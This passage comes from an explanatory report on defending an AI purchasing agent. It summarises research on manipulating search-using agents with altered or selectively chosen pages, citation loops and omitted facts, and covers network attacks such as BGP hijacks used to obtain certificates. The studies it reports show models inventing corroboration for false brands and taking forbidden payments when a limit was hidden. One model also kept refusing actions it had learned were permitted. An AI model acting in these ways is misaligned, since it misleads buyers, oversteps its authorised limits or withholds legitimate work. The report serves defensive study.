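|---|---|---|---|---|
| STORM | 28.4 | 76.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| Co-STORM | 12.5 | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| OmniThink | 5.9 | 57.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

The range of 38–51% in the paper's abstract comes from the last column. The fourth column is the better estimate of the overall risk for these questions because it includes the runs in which the altered page never appeared. Altering three pages instead of one raised the fourth-column rates to between 32.8% and 45.8%.

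STORM retrieved the most pages, came across the altered one most often and named the invented product most often. The systems differ in too many ways to attribute this to the number of pages alone. Still, the result suggests that reading widely doesn't in itself make an agent safe, because each extra search is another chance to come across the altered page. When the systems received whole Reddit threads with the false passage at the very end, the passage made up at most 3.9% of the retrieved text, but they still named the product in 30–53% of the runs in which the thread came up.

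Exposure depended heavily on the topic. Questions about cancelling a broadband contract repeatedly led to forum threads, but the altered page never came up for questions about weight-loss supplements. Zhang and colleagues suggest that health authorities and similar sources fill those results.

Other health questions were less safe. After an early draft of the paper appeared, moderators of a medical supplement forum said people were already trying this on their forum. The researchers then ran 460 questions adapted from such forums, mostly about compounds with little evidence behind them. The altered material came up in 21.5% of runs, and 10% of the reports named a compound that doesn't exist.

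These results show that the route works, but they are a poor guide to current commercial products. All three systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The count includes any report that named the product, a weaker standard than SearchGEO's judged recommendation. Zhang and colleagues chose not to attack OpenAI's and Google's deep-research services, because that would have meant publishing falsehoods on the live web, but they did compare the services' citations on the same questions. User-written pages made up 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations and 0.4% of OpenAI Deep Research's. Citations don't show everything an agent read, but a gap that wide suggests that the developer's choice of sources has a large effect on exposure.

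The obvious remedy is to block user-written sites. When the researchers blocked eight such platforms for Co-STORM, it retrieved 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5, and an automated quality score fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They warn that the score is not very sensitive to the loss of first-hand experience, which is what people go to forums for. An agent that checks safety certificates doesn't need first-hand experience, so the hospital would lose almost nothing by blocking these sites, but it would still be exposed to the supplier's own website.

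### The answer gives little sign of trouble

Several of the experiments suggest that a buyer would not notice anything odd by reading the agent's explanation. In Shah and Ozgur's tests, the models reported high confidence while their accuracy collapsed.

The models also invented support that a reader could take for independent confirmation of the false claims. Asked about screen protectors, Claude Opus 4.7 described a fictitious brand as frequently recommended in technical communities and as having survived repeated drop tests. None of the altered pages contained either claim. Across FORGE, answers that recommended a fictitious brand contained 1.5 to 11 times as many phrases like these as answers that didn't.

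Luo and Chen tested two small models with and without reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Attack success was 18 percentage points higher with reasoning in one model and 9 points higher in the other. However, when models noticed the invented brand and rejected it, their reasoning was about six times as long as when they accepted it. Sustained scrutiny seems to help, but the models seldom applied it unprompted. Results from two small models are also weak evidence about how larger ones reason.

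Asking a model to check its own answer has a similar weakness. Chen, Ren and colleagues had answers to SearchGEO's consumer technology questions rated for credibility from 0 to 1, both by the model that wrote them and by a separate model that didn't know whether an attack had taken place. After failed attacks the two ratings were close, averaging 0.80 from the authoring models and 0.75 from the separate model. After successful attacks the averages were 0.61 and 0.30, so the separate model detected a problem that the authoring models mostly missed.

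Attacks that failed by the strict count, and so are left out of the success rate, could still influence the answer. In 15% of the cases where three linked false sources did not win a recommendation, the answer still moved substantially towards the attacker's position compared with the same model's answer to clean results.

### Why two tests rank the same models in opposite order

SearchGEO and FORGE, published in the same month, would lead someone choosing a model for a purchasing agent to opposite conclusions about Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. In SearchGEO, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the attacker's product, while Gemini 3 Flash did so in 31.4% of cases, the worst result of the 13 models. In FORGE, Gemini 3 Flash recommended the invented brand in 13.3% of its answers, the best result of the 12 models, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 49.8%.

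The conflict is larger when similar attacks are compared than the averages suggest. SearchGEO's 31.4% average covers six kinds of attack, including three that relied on hidden text or altered search extracts and seldom worked on any model. FORGE's main test altered three pages. The closest equivalent in SearchGEO is the attack with three agreeing false sources, which succeeded 72.7% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash and never against Claude Sonnet 4.6.

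Different standards of success don't explain it either. FORGE counts it as a success if an invented brand appears anywhere in a list of five, which is easier to achieve than a judged recommendation. But Luo and Chen also recorded how often the invented brand came first, which happened 5% of the time with Gemini 3 Flash and 30% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both rates are lower than under the looser standard, but the order of the two models is the same.

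Luo and Chen's additional tests point to the real causes. They repeated the attack with wholly fabricated pages, as in SearchGEO, instead of real pages with a brand name swapped. In a separate test, they kept the swapped names but used English pages and products in three categories.

| Test | Language | False pages | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and Chen, all 225 products | Chinese | Brand name swapped | 13.3% | 49.8% |
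| Luo and Chen, 75 of the products | Chinese | Brand name swapped | 19% | 47% |
| Luo and Chen, the same 75 | Chinese | Wholly fabricated | 56% | 24% |
| Luo and Chen, three categories | Chinese | Brand name swapped | 22% | 67% |
| Luo and Chen, matching categories | English | Brand name swapped | 60% | 47% |
| Chen, Ren and colleagues, three agreeing sources | English | Wholly fabricated | 72.7% | 0.0% |

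Either change is enough to reverse the order. Fabricated pages made Gemini 3 Flash much more vulnerable and Claude Sonnet 4.6 less vulnerable. Luo and Chen suspect that Claude Sonnet 4.6 filters out articles that read as synthetic. Such a filter would have nothing to detect in a real page with one name changed.

Moving to English had the same effect on the order, and here the models' knowledge is a plausible cause. Gemini 3 Flash recommended the invented brand in 7% of answers about Chinese phones and skincare, but in 70% of answers about the English equivalents. The English test also used new products and a different country's search results, with only 30 answers per model, so language may not fully explain the difference.

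These two factors explain the reversal but not Claude Sonnet 4.6's perfect score. Under the FORGE conditions closest to SearchGEO, it still recommended the invented brand in 24% and 47% of answers. The ability to search again probably explains little, because in SearchGEO the model averaged only 0.12 searches per case beyond the prepared results. According to Chen, Ren and colleagues, it often remarked that some results looked coordinated and answered from the rest. The form of the question may have made it easier to set those results aside. FORGE told the models to give their recommendations directly and asked for five, so a model could include a doubtful brand lower on the list. Most SearchGEO questions concerned health, money or legal trouble, where a model has more reason to be careful. It would not be difficult to run both models on both kinds of page, in both languages and with both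 kinds of question, and doing so would settle the matter.

The software around the model also changed the results. Chen, Ren and colleagues reran three models inside OpenClaw with its default settings. DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved, with its rate falling from 20.1% to 12.9%. Gemini 3 Flash got slightly worse overall and much worse against a single source posing as an institution, where its rate rose from 27.3% to 59.1%. A prompt telling the models to scrutinise and cross-check sources lowered all three rates by 7 to 11 points. In FORGE, a prompt with a similar purpose raised the average rate.

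A vulnerability score therefore applies only to the combination of model, software, language and subject tested. The hospital can use published rankings to shortlist models, but it should choose among them by testing each one in its own agent, on its own kind of question.

### Trapping an agent in a loop of references

An attacker can also waste an agent's effort without persuading it of anything. In the other main part of POTEMKIN, Zhan and colleagues had agents follow references through a collection of 9,878 real academic papers. They inserted fake papers that cited other fake papers in loops, which led the agent back to where it had entered after two, three or five steps. Each agent had ten tool calls per task.

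GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B entered the loop in about 95% of runs, DeepSeek-V3 in 74.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 25.3%. Once inside, these models spent 43% to 73% of their steps on fake papers, and the length of the loop made little difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually left the loop soonest. It often noted that expected papers were missing and fell back on its prior knowledge.

Llama-3-70B entered the loop in only 5.6% of runs, but this low rate does not make it the best result. It opened a paper and followed a reference in just eight of its 450 runs, and it entered the loop in seven of those eight. A low failure rate can mean that an agent did very little, so a tester should always check how much of the task it attempted.

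Resisting false claims did not keep a model out of loops. Among five newer models tested later, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least affected by false passages, yet it entered the loop in 58% of runs. The five entered it in 72.7% of runs on average, the same rate as the four older models that had used their tools properly, though the newer models wasted fewer steps inside the loop, 36% on average.

The experiment covers only academic references, and an agent can enter a loop without reaching a false conclusion. Loops still matter for isolation because most agents have a limit on steps or cost. An agent that uses half its budget in a loop may run out before it reaches the honest sources.

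### Newer models

Most of these figures are for models that are no longer current. Shah and Ozgur tested nothing newer than GPT-5, and the main POTEMKIN runs used GPT-4o and others of its generation. The Claude, GPT and Gemini models in FORGE and SearchGEO are more recent, but their developers have since released newer generations.

The best evidence of a trend comes from Zhan and colleagues, who repeated the false-passage test on the five newer models with five of the ten passages false. Drift ranged from 26.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 52.4% for DeepSeek-V3.2, with GPT-5.2 at 39.1%. The average was 42.5%, down from 58.4% for the older five. That is a real improvement, but about two in five of the verdicts the newer models gave in this test were still wrong.

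*When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) tested the most recent models in any of these experiments, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Each test gave the model ten pages, one of which had been rewritten to influence the answer. Claude Opus 4.8, a leading model released in 2026, used that page as a supporting source in roughly half of its answers. This is a looser standard than a recommendation, since a model can cite a page for something harmless, so the figure can't be compared with FORGE's or SearchGEO's.

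## When everything the agent sees is true but selected

In most of the experiments described so far, the attacker showed the agent something false. An attacker who controls retrieval can mislead the agent without falsifying anything. If a glove supplier has both satisfied and dissatisfied customers, a search tool that returns only the satisfied customers' reviews will mislead the hospital's agent, even though real buyers wrote those reviews in good faith.

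### Ten genuine reviews out of a hundred

Suppose a supplier has 100 reviews, all genuine. A good supplier would have 90 favourable reviews and 10 reporting problems such as torn gloves, while a poor one would have 50 of each. The purchasing agent has no prior reason to favour either possibility, so it gives each a 50% probability. It then reads ten reviews, all favourable.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change this should make:

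odds after reading = odds before × P(ten favourable, if good) / P(ten favourable, if poor)

If the ten reviews were drawn at random, all ten would be favourable 33% of the time for a good supplier and 0.06% of the time for a poor one. That is a ratio of about 557 to 1, so an agent that started at 50% should now be 99.8% sure that the supplier is good. If the supplier picked the reviews, either kind of supplier could easily find ten favourable ones, so the ratio is 1 and the agent should stay at 50%.

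| How the ten reviews reached the agent | Chance of ten favourable, good supplier | Chance of ten favourable, poor supplier | Probability that the supplier is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 33% | 0.06% | 99.8% |
| 10% chance that someone picked favourable ones, otherwise random | 39.7% | 10.1% | 80% |
| Someone certainly picked favourable ones | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The middle row is the realistic one, because an agent rarely knows how its documents were chosen. A 10% suspicion of selection cuts the odds that the supplier is good from 557 to 1 to about 4 to 1. Under the same suspicion, seeing twenty favourable reviews and no complaints should lower the agent's confidence further, to 65%, because a random sample of even a good supplier's reviews would seldom be so uniform. The agent would do better to draw its own ten reviews at random from the full hundred, or to ask for something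 a poor supplier could not provide, such as sixty favourable reviews. These would prove the supplier is good even if it picked them itself, since a poor one has only 50.

Economists have studied the same problem in sellers who choose what to disclose. In the standard model, which *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) traces to papers by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981, buyers assume that a seller who withholds information is hiding something bad. The best sellers therefore disclose everything, the next best must follow to avoid looking worse than they are, and so on until nobody can hide anything. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) notes that this process fails when buyers don't know how much evidence the seller holds and the seller can't prove that there is no more. An agent on the web is usually in the same position as those buyers. A review site that displays the total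 number of reviews and their average score removes much of the uncertainty, unless the attacker runs the site.

### One missing fact can lead to a forbidden action

In *EpiSEM-Bench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do when a tool silently leaves out a fact that matters. They built 300 pairs of tasks in areas such as finance, travel and document sharing. In one pair, a user asks the agent to pay a registered request for $42,800. Its approver may authorise single payments of up to $30,000 in one version and $50,000 in the other, so only the second version allows the payment. The researchers then removed facts such as this limit from everything the agent's ordinary tools returned, however often the agent asked. All the remaining information was true.

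With every fact available, GPT-6-Luna carried out the forbidden action in 3.0% of tasks, Claude-Haiku-5.5 in 5.3% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 13.7%. With facts missing, the rates were 21.0%, 33.3% and 65.0%. These higher rates count a task as failed if any tested omission led to the forbidden action, so they overstate the danger of a single omission. For GPT-6-Luna, the average over all tested omissions was 7.9%. The GPT and Claude models were the fast versions in their families, and larger versions may take the forbidden action less often.

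### An audit that measures the effect of selection

A defender can estimate in advance how far one-sided evidence will move a particular agent. Usman (2026), in *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context*, asked models to make six decisions about a company's remote-work policy, each with three options running from office-centred to remote. Before deciding, the model read five short arguments, which all favoured the office in one run and remote work in the other. The number of steps between the two choices measures the model's susceptibility on that question.

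Usman then repeated the comparison with 45 other one-sided arguments to see whether the short test predicted the result of the long one. The main trial covered 18 combinations of model and decision, using three families of open-weight models that had not been used to design the method. The two tests ranked the combinations similarly, with a Spearman correlation of 0.855 (1 would mean an identical order). Thirteen combinations shifted materially in the long test, and the short test predicted the direction of 12. On office attendance, for instance, five arguments moved Granite 4 by 0.95 of a step and 45 moved it by a full step.

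Usman ran a separate control to test whether the choice of arguments or their order caused the shift. A susceptible model's decisions changed when Usman varied only which side the arguments came from, keeping their topic, length and strength the same. Reordering identical arguments had no detectable effect.

Order matters more when an agent has to decide which results to open. If it opens only a few, whoever ranks them is also selecting its evidence. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave ten models a results page with one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral. Listing the wrong document above the right one, instead of below it, made nine of the models more likely to adopt the wrong answer, by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. When the models received all the evidence in full, without searching, order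 made a detectable difference to only one of the ten. With the wrong document first, Claude Opus 5 adopted the wrong answer in none of the 58 runs where it opened the right document, and in 43% of the runs where it left that document unopened.

Telling the model about the selection helped surprisingly little. Usman added a warning that an untrusted system had chosen the documents and might have overrepresented one view. In the review example, knowing this should bring the agent most of the way back to 50%. Across seven model families, the warning reduced the average effect by 0.025 of a step.

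Three versions of OpenAI's Codex agent did much better. None of their 18 combinations shifted significantly under 45 one-sided arguments, although the largest shift was 0.40 of a step. Usman doesn't treat this as proof that they are robust, and can't tell whether the model or the software around it explains the result. The whole study also uses invented arguments about one topic, on which reasonable people disagree. The effect may be smaller or larger when the question is whether a certificate is valid.

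The hospital can still copy the method. Its engineers would choose a decision that matters, such as whether to approve a supplier, reject it or refer it to a buyer. They would collect five documents favouring approval and five comparable ones favouring rejection, then run the agent with each set and with no documents. If the results differed widely, they would test the complete system with realistic search results and put controls on retrieval before letting the agent place orders. They would repeat the audit after any change to the model, prompt or surrounding software.

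A narrow gap doesn't show that the agent is safe. Usman's audit raised no false alarms but missed four of the 13 affected combinations, so the engineers should also run full tests on a sample of the decisions that looked safe. They should present the documents the way the agent will receive them, because the short test used a social-media feed and its results did not significantly predict how models responded to a retrieved set of documents.

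### True fragments and a conclusion none of them supports

Selection can also lead an agent to a claim that appears in none of its documents. *Lying with Truths* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, ACL 2026) tested this with tweets about six real events, including the Charlie Hebdo attack and the Sydney café siege. The researchers built feeds from tweets labelled as true or as non-rumours, choosing and arranging them to suggest a particular rumour without presenting it as fact. A model then read each feed and judged whether the rumour was true.

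The headline success rate of 74.4% is an average over eight proprietary models, which ranged from 42.4% for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 91.5% for the older Claude 3 Haiku. The six open-weight models averaged about 70%. In one case, the feed placed a police officer at the start of the Charlie Hebdo attack and later reported his death, and the model inferred that he was the first victim. In another, a count of 13 people appeared near reports about hostages, and the model took it as the number of hostages.

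"Success" here means that the model accepted a rumour the feed did not establish. Some of the rumours were false, and others were only unverified. The evidence is mixed for the paper's claim that stronger reasoning makes models more susceptible. Asking two small models to reason step by step raised their acceptance by 3.1 and 4.7 points, but the largest GPT-4.1 model accepted the fewest rumours in its family, 65.9% against 85.5% for the smallest.

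In November 2026, Hu, He and colleagues published *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, which reports the same 74.4% average as *Lying with Truths* but an open-weight average of 70.3% instead of 70.6%. The six rates listed in *Lying with Truths* also average 70.3%, so the lower figure is not a new measurement. The two papers share five authors, the dataset, the procedure and the 14 models. The later paper extends the earlier one and is not an independent replication.

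It does give fuller results on whether a second look corrects the error. Five copies of a model read the same feed, and the system accepted a rumour if at least three of them did. Acceptance stayed between 59.6% and 75.0% across groups of models. The votes added little because all five readers had the same evidence. In another version, a judge model read the feed along with the five reports and their reasoning, and acceptance was 57.7–69.5%. This was a weak test of review, because the judge was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small model that had accepted 76.8% of the rumours when it read the feeds itself. It also couldn't search for other evidence. A stronger judge with its own access to sources might do much better.

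### Why checking each statement misses the problem

Schlichtkrull proposed defending against false content by checking claims against outside evidence. In these experiments, every retrieved statement would pass that check, because the reviews are genuine and the officer was at the scene. The error comes from a missing document or from a link that the agent supplied, and checking the retrieved statements one by one catches neither.

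People can be misled in the same way. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), a model arguing for conspiracy theories was less persuasive when instructed to use accurate information, but it still raised people's belief in them by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context.

*Factual Yet One-Sided* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of true but one-sided documents on answers to 210 questions about controversial subjects. Two people examined 252 of the 588 added documents and found that every one contained verifiable claims with supporting sources, so a fact-checker would have had no grounds for removing any of those 252. The researchers scored answers from −1 (all against) to +1 (all in favour). When the added documents made up an average of 18.9% of the debate material on a topic, the score moved to +0.373 or −0.325,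 depending on which side they supported. Even a share of 6.4% produced a detectable shift.

### Searching for the opposite claim

Yang and colleagues also tested a remedy. A small classifier labelled the first 20 retrieved documents by side, and the software gave the model two in favour, two against and one neutral, looking as far as the 50th result if a side had too few. In the case that had reached +0.373, this lowered the score to +0.153. A prompt warning the model that its material might be unbalanced lowered it only to +0.256. The two measures together lowered it to +0.024. As in Usman's study, changing the evidence did more than warning the model about it.

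Balancing works only if documents on the other side exist and the agent can retrieve them. It also suits open debates better than questions of fact. If a regulator has withdrawn a supplier's certificate, an even split between the regulator's notice and the supplier's pages would give the supplier far too much weight.

An agent can instead look for contrary evidence, and it may need to even when nobody is attacking it. Xiao and Yu had a user suggest a wrong answer and ask the agent to check it, as a buyer might by writing "I think this supplier is certified, can you check?" The suggestion reduced accuracy by 43.5 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 42.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because their searches returned the contrary documents less often. Three of the Claude models showed no detectable effect.

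The researchers then added an instruction to search for evidence against the leading hypothesis before answering. Accuracy rose by 30.1 points for GLM-5 and 23.0 for Qwen3-Next, and the two GPT models also improved. MiniMax M2.5 opened contrary documents more often but became 10.5 points less accurate, so finding contrary evidence doesn't guarantee that a model will weigh it properly. Xiao and Yu call these tests exploratory. Each invented world held fewer than 30 documents of a sentence or two, and contrary evidence was always available.

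An attacker who controls the search service can hide the withdrawal of a supplier's certificate. The agent would search for "supplier certificate withdrawn", get no results, and might take that as confirmation that the certificate is still valid.

### Asking what evidence should exist

An empty result means something only if the search covered the place where the evidence would be. If the purchasing agent finds no recall notice among 20 search results, it should conclude that it doesn't know whether there has been a recall, but it can rule one out if the regulator's complete register contains no notice. Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026) tested this distinction in *When Absence Is Evidence* by keeping the question and the listed facts the same and changing only how complete the list was. Models from three families often recognised a complete list but also treated partial lists as complete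 when the text didn't explicitly say they were partial. Changing the prompt mostly replaced one error with the other, so that the models answered either "no" or "unknown" too readily.

Models are also poor at noticing gaps. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that they did badly at detecting text removed from a document, but much better when a placeholder marked each gap. A tool that can't supply a field should therefore mark the value as missing instead of dropping the field. That protects against faults and careless design, but a hostile tool won't label its omissions.

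The agent then has to get the missing fact from another source. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this by adding an independent audit source that returned everything the ordinary tools had left out, but only if the agent queried it. With this source available, all ten models took forbidden actions in fewer tasks, given the same omissions. Many still acted without querying it. The strictest measure required an agent to query the source, refuse the forbidden version of the task and complete the permitted one. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did this 58.4% of the time, GPT-6-Luna 30.5% and GLM-4.7-Flash never. GPT-6-Luna often refused payments and other actions even after learning that they were allowed.

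That audit source was always accurate, complete and available, which a real one may not be. Still, the results suggest that the hospital shouldn't leave the model to decide whether to check. Its purchasing software could hold a fixed list of the records every order requires, such as the certifier's entry, the regulator's recall register and the buyer's spending limit. For each one, it would log whether the agent found the record, searched a complete register and found nothing, or couldn't get an answer. If the agent couldn't get an answer, the software would stop the order. None of these experiments tested such a checklist, but it would handle the two steps where the models failed most often, noticing that information was missing and deciding to check.

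### Recording which links the agent inferred

A checklist covers missing records but not the connections an agent makes between the records it has. Hu, He and colleagues cite a case Anthropic reported in which a Claude agent decided that a real company was part of an authorised security exercise, partly because the company's name resembled the fictional target's. A purchasing agent could make the same mistake by accepting a genuine certificate that belongs to a different company with a similar name.

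They propose that agents record which fragments support a conclusion and which connections the agent added. A reviewer could then see that "the certificate belongs to this supplier" was a guess, and check the company number. They did not test such a record, but they tested a related tool, Grounded Monitor, which labels each post by whether it establishes the claim or only makes it plausible. It raises an alarm when a feed strongly promotes a claim that no single post establishes.

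The monitor flagged 91.1% of the misleading feeds and 4.4% of ordinary feeds about the same events. When four models received its warnings and could also answer "uncertain", their decisions became 5.6 to 29.0 points more accurate. But the test contained 158 rumours and 80 true claims, so a model that accepted nothing would have scored 66.4%. With the monitor, the models scored only 68.3–76.8% on versions with fictional names, and each scored lower on the versions with real names. Some of the improvement may come from letting the models answer "uncertain".

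The monitor also has trouble with true conclusions that depend on several documents. It found a post that directly established the claim in only 38.8% of the feeds built around true claims. Many of the hospital's own checks depend on two documents, one showing that a certificate is valid and another showing which company holds it. A useful monitor would have to accept the pair when the company numbers match and flag it when only the names match.

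## Secure the network path and check it from several places

A list of required records protects the hospital only if the agent fetches each record from the genuine server and receives it unaltered. To open the certifier's register, the agent's software looks up the server's address, reaches the server through other networks, and sets up an encrypted connection with it. An intermediary can interfere at each step.

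| Step | What an intermediary can do without protection | Usual protection | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name lookup (DNS) | Give the address of a different server | DNSSEC signatures | Block or delay the lookup |
| Routing (BGP) | Divert traffic to a different machine | Signed route records (RPKI) and networks that enforce them | Drop traffic, or divert it by a route that passes the check |
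| Connection (TLS) | Read and rewrite requests and pages | Encryption and certificates | Block or delay traffic |

### Name lookup

The domain name system (DNS) translates a site's name into a numerical address. The agent's machine sends the name to a resolver, a lookup service usually run by an internet provider, cloud company or employer. The resolver queries a series of name servers, ending with the one responsible for the certifier's domain. Ordinary replies include no proof of where they came from, so the resolver, or anyone who can alter its traffic, could send the agent to an impostor's server.

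DNSSEC adds digital signatures to DNS replies. Each level of the system signs a record identifying the key of the level below, so software that has the root key can check the whole chain. Replies that a name doesn't exist are also signed, so an intermediary can withhold a signed record but can't convincingly claim that it doesn't exist. This works only if the domain's owner signs its records and the agent or its resolver checks the signatures. An agent that leaves the checking to its resolver has to trust the resolver and the connection to it.

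### Routing

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks. Each uses the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can reach, and they pass the information on. BGP has no built-in check that an announcement is true, so a false one can divert traffic meant for the certifier to another network. This is called a hijack. Some hijacks divert traffic from almost the whole internet, while others affect only the parts where networks prefer the false route to the real one.

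The main protection is the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), a collection of signed records in which the holder of an address block names the network that may announce it. Other networks can then reject announcements that conflict with these records. This is called route-origin validation. If a block has no record, networks still accept announcements for it.

Several organisations publish measurements of how many routes these records cover, including the US standards agency NIST. Its monitor collects every pairing of address block and announcing network seen in a day and classes each as valid, invalid or not found, according to NIST's *Validation Results of Unique IPv4 Prefix/Origin Pairs using Global RPKI*. Gorman's *Routing Security Update* reports that 61.7% of pairs were valid on 1 April 2026 for IPv4, the older of the two address formats. The figure has probably risen since.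 Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* reports that coverage in China jumped from 4% to 81% between April and July, which raised coverage in the Asia-Pacific region from 55% to 77%.

Records help only where networks enforce them. APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) found that 26.6% of vantage points worldwide had route-origin validation in February. Protection extends beyond those vantage points because many of the largest networks reject invalid routes, and Kentik finds that such routes rarely spread beyond a third of the internet. The hospital could still be in that third, so its engineers should ask its internet provider and cloud host whether they enforce the records. Even then, the check covers only the network named as the origin of a route, not the networks in between.

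### The encrypted connection

Transport Layer Security (TLS), the encryption used for addresses that begin with "https", can protect a page even when the lookup or the routing has been compromised. The server presents a certificate, in which a certificate authority confirms that a cryptographic key belongs to the named site. The agent's software checks that the authority is on its trusted list, that the name matches the site it requested and that the certificate has not expired. The server proves that it holds the matching private key, and the two machines agree on temporary keys for the session. If anyone alters the traffic after that, an integrity check fails and the software closes the connection.

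If the agent's software checks certificates, it should reject an impostor who receives diverted traffic. Developers sometimes switch the check off to get past an error during testing and forget to switch it back on. An engineer can check for this by pointing each of the agent's tools at two test servers, one with an expired certificate and one with a certificate for another name. Every tool should refuse to connect to either server. Each tool needs its own test because a browser tool and a code library on the same machine can have different settings.

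### How hijacks produced genuine certificates

Before issuing a certificate, a certificate authority must check that the applicant controls the site. It typically asks the applicant to put a particular file on the site, then fetches it. The authority can't rely on a certificate for this check, so it depends on DNS and BGP, the two steps that TLS was supposed to make safe.

In *Bamboozling Certificate Authorities with BGP* (2018), Birge-Lee, Sun and colleagues demonstrated this weakness in practice. They registered domains solely for the experiment, hosted them on addresses they controlled, diverted the traffic and applied for certificates as an outsider would. All five leading authorities (Let's Encrypt, GoDaddy, Comodo, Symantec and GlobalSign) issued the certificates in less than ten minutes, with no human review and with checks from only one place. The certificates were properly signed,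 so an agent that made every check correctly would have accepted the impostor's server.

The researchers proposed that certificate authorities repeat the check from several vantage points, since a local hijack diverts traffic from only part of the internet and a check from elsewhere can still reach the real domain. They estimated the benefit with a model of internet routing and a sample of 1.8 million certificates. If Let's Encrypt checked only from its own data centre, a local hijack would succeed 39% of the time on average. A second vantage point would cut this to 15%. With a third, the attacker's chance of success would be at most 10% for 74% of the domains.

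These results assume well-chosen locations but are otherwise conservative, because the calculation gave each set of vantage points credit only for its best-placed member. Adding vantage points does not help against a hijack that diverts traffic from everywhere. To counter such hijacks, Birge-Lee and colleagues proposed that authorities wait before issuing a certificate when a route is unusually new. In a simulation, a rule that delayed one in 800 legitimate certificates would have forced an attacker to sustain the broadest kind of hijack for 30 hours, giving network engineers time to notice and stop it.

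Let's Encrypt began testing the remedy with remote vantage points in Ohio and Frankfurt. Birge-Lee and colleagues didn't consider these diverse enough because, despite the distance between them, both were in Amazon's network and probably used similar routes. Let's Encrypt planned to use different networks in the full release.

### How many vantage points must agree

Criminals have used the same weakness. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC067v3* (2024) cites attacks on users of two cryptocurrency services, KLAYswap and Celer Bridge, in which hijackers obtained certificates and impersonated real sites. The forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree common rules, voted in July 2024 to require checks from several vantage points, with no votes against. The ballot acknowledged that RPKI can limit global hijacks but argued that local ones remained a serious threat. *Securing Internet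 Applications from Routing Attacks* (Sun, Apostolaki and colleagues, 2020) had likewise argued that applications need their own defences as well as those in the network.

Version 2.2.8 of the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* requires a certificate authority to run its check from a primary location and repeat it from remote vantage points. If too many remote points fail to confirm the result, the authority must not issue the certificate. The minimum number of remote points rises in stages, from two in 2025 to five on 15 December 2026.

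| In force from | Remote vantage points (minimum) | Failures to confirm allowed | Remote points a hijacker must capture | Chance of success in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 September 2025 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 24.5% |
| 15 March 2026 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 13.2% |
| 15 June 2026 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 6.5% |
| 15 December 2026 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 3.1% |

The last column is a rough illustration. It assumes that a hijack captures any one location with a probability of 39%, the average that Birge-Lee and colleagues found for a single vantage point, and that the locations are independent. The hijacker has to capture the primary location and at least four of the five remote ones:

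0.39 × (5 × 0.39⁴ × 0.61 + 0.39⁵) ≈ 3.1%

Suppose an authority has its primary location in Denver and remote vantage points in Virginia, São Paulo, Frankfurt, Singapore and Johannesburg. A hijacker applies for a certificate in the glove certifier's name and captures the traffic from Denver, Virginia and São Paulo. The other three reach the real site and don't find the file, so the authority refuses. If the certifier itself applies while Singapore is offline, four remote points confirm the file and the authority can issue the certificate. If Johannesburg fails as well, the certifier has to try again, and the authority can't reuse confirmations from the failed attempt.

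The number of failures an authority may ignore matters as much as the number of vantage points. An authority with six or more remote points may ignore two failures instead of one. By the same calculation, moving from five points to six raises the hijacker's chance of success from 3.1% to 6.5%, because the hijacker still needs to capture only four and has more to choose from. The chance does not fall below 3.1% until the authority uses eight points.

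It is generous to assume that vantage points are independent, since a hijack that captures one often captures others with similar routes. The rules address this mainly through geography. Vantage points must be at least 500 km apart, and those that confirm the result must lie in at least two of the world's five internet registry regions. But the definition doesn't require different network operators, so an authority could apparently comply by using five data centres owned by one cloud company. The researchers identified this problem in Ohio and Frankfurt.

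The vantage points are also not allowed to share a DNS cache, because one false address in it would reach them all. An attacker can target a domain's name servers as well as its website, and *How Effective is Multiple-Vantage-Point Domain Control Validation?* (Cimaszewski, Birge-Lee and colleagues, 2023) includes this possibility in its security model. Since March 2026, authorities have also had to check DNSSEC signatures from the primary location. CA/Browser Forum (2025) expected this to reduce the risk meaningfully for domains that have configured DNSSEC properly.

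A wrongly issued certificate remains usable until it expires or software receives notice that the authority has revoked it. The maximum lifetime is now 200 days, and it will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029.

### Fetching an agent's sources from several places

The hospital can use the same method for the few records that an order depends on. Its software could fetch the certifier's entry for the glove supplier through the hospital's own network and through small servers rented from different companies in two other regions. A local hijack would probably make the copies differ, and so would a site that shows a different page to visitors from the hospital's network.

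Certificate authorities have an easier comparison because they look for one exact value. Ordinary pages change between visits even without an attack, so the hospital's software should compare only the fields that matter, such as the company number, the certificate's status and its expiry date. It should fetch all the copies within a minute or so, to reduce the chance that the certifier updates the register between fetches.

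The ban on shared caches applies here too, because if all three servers send their requests through one page-fetching service, it may give each of them the same stored copy. A refusal again counts as a missing answer, not as agreement.

A certificate authority loses little by refusing a request, since an honest applicant can try again, but a hospital that is short of gloves has less time. When the copies disagree, the software should save all of them and pass the order to a buyer. Retrying until the copies match would discard the best evidence of an attack.

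### A public log that exposes false certificates

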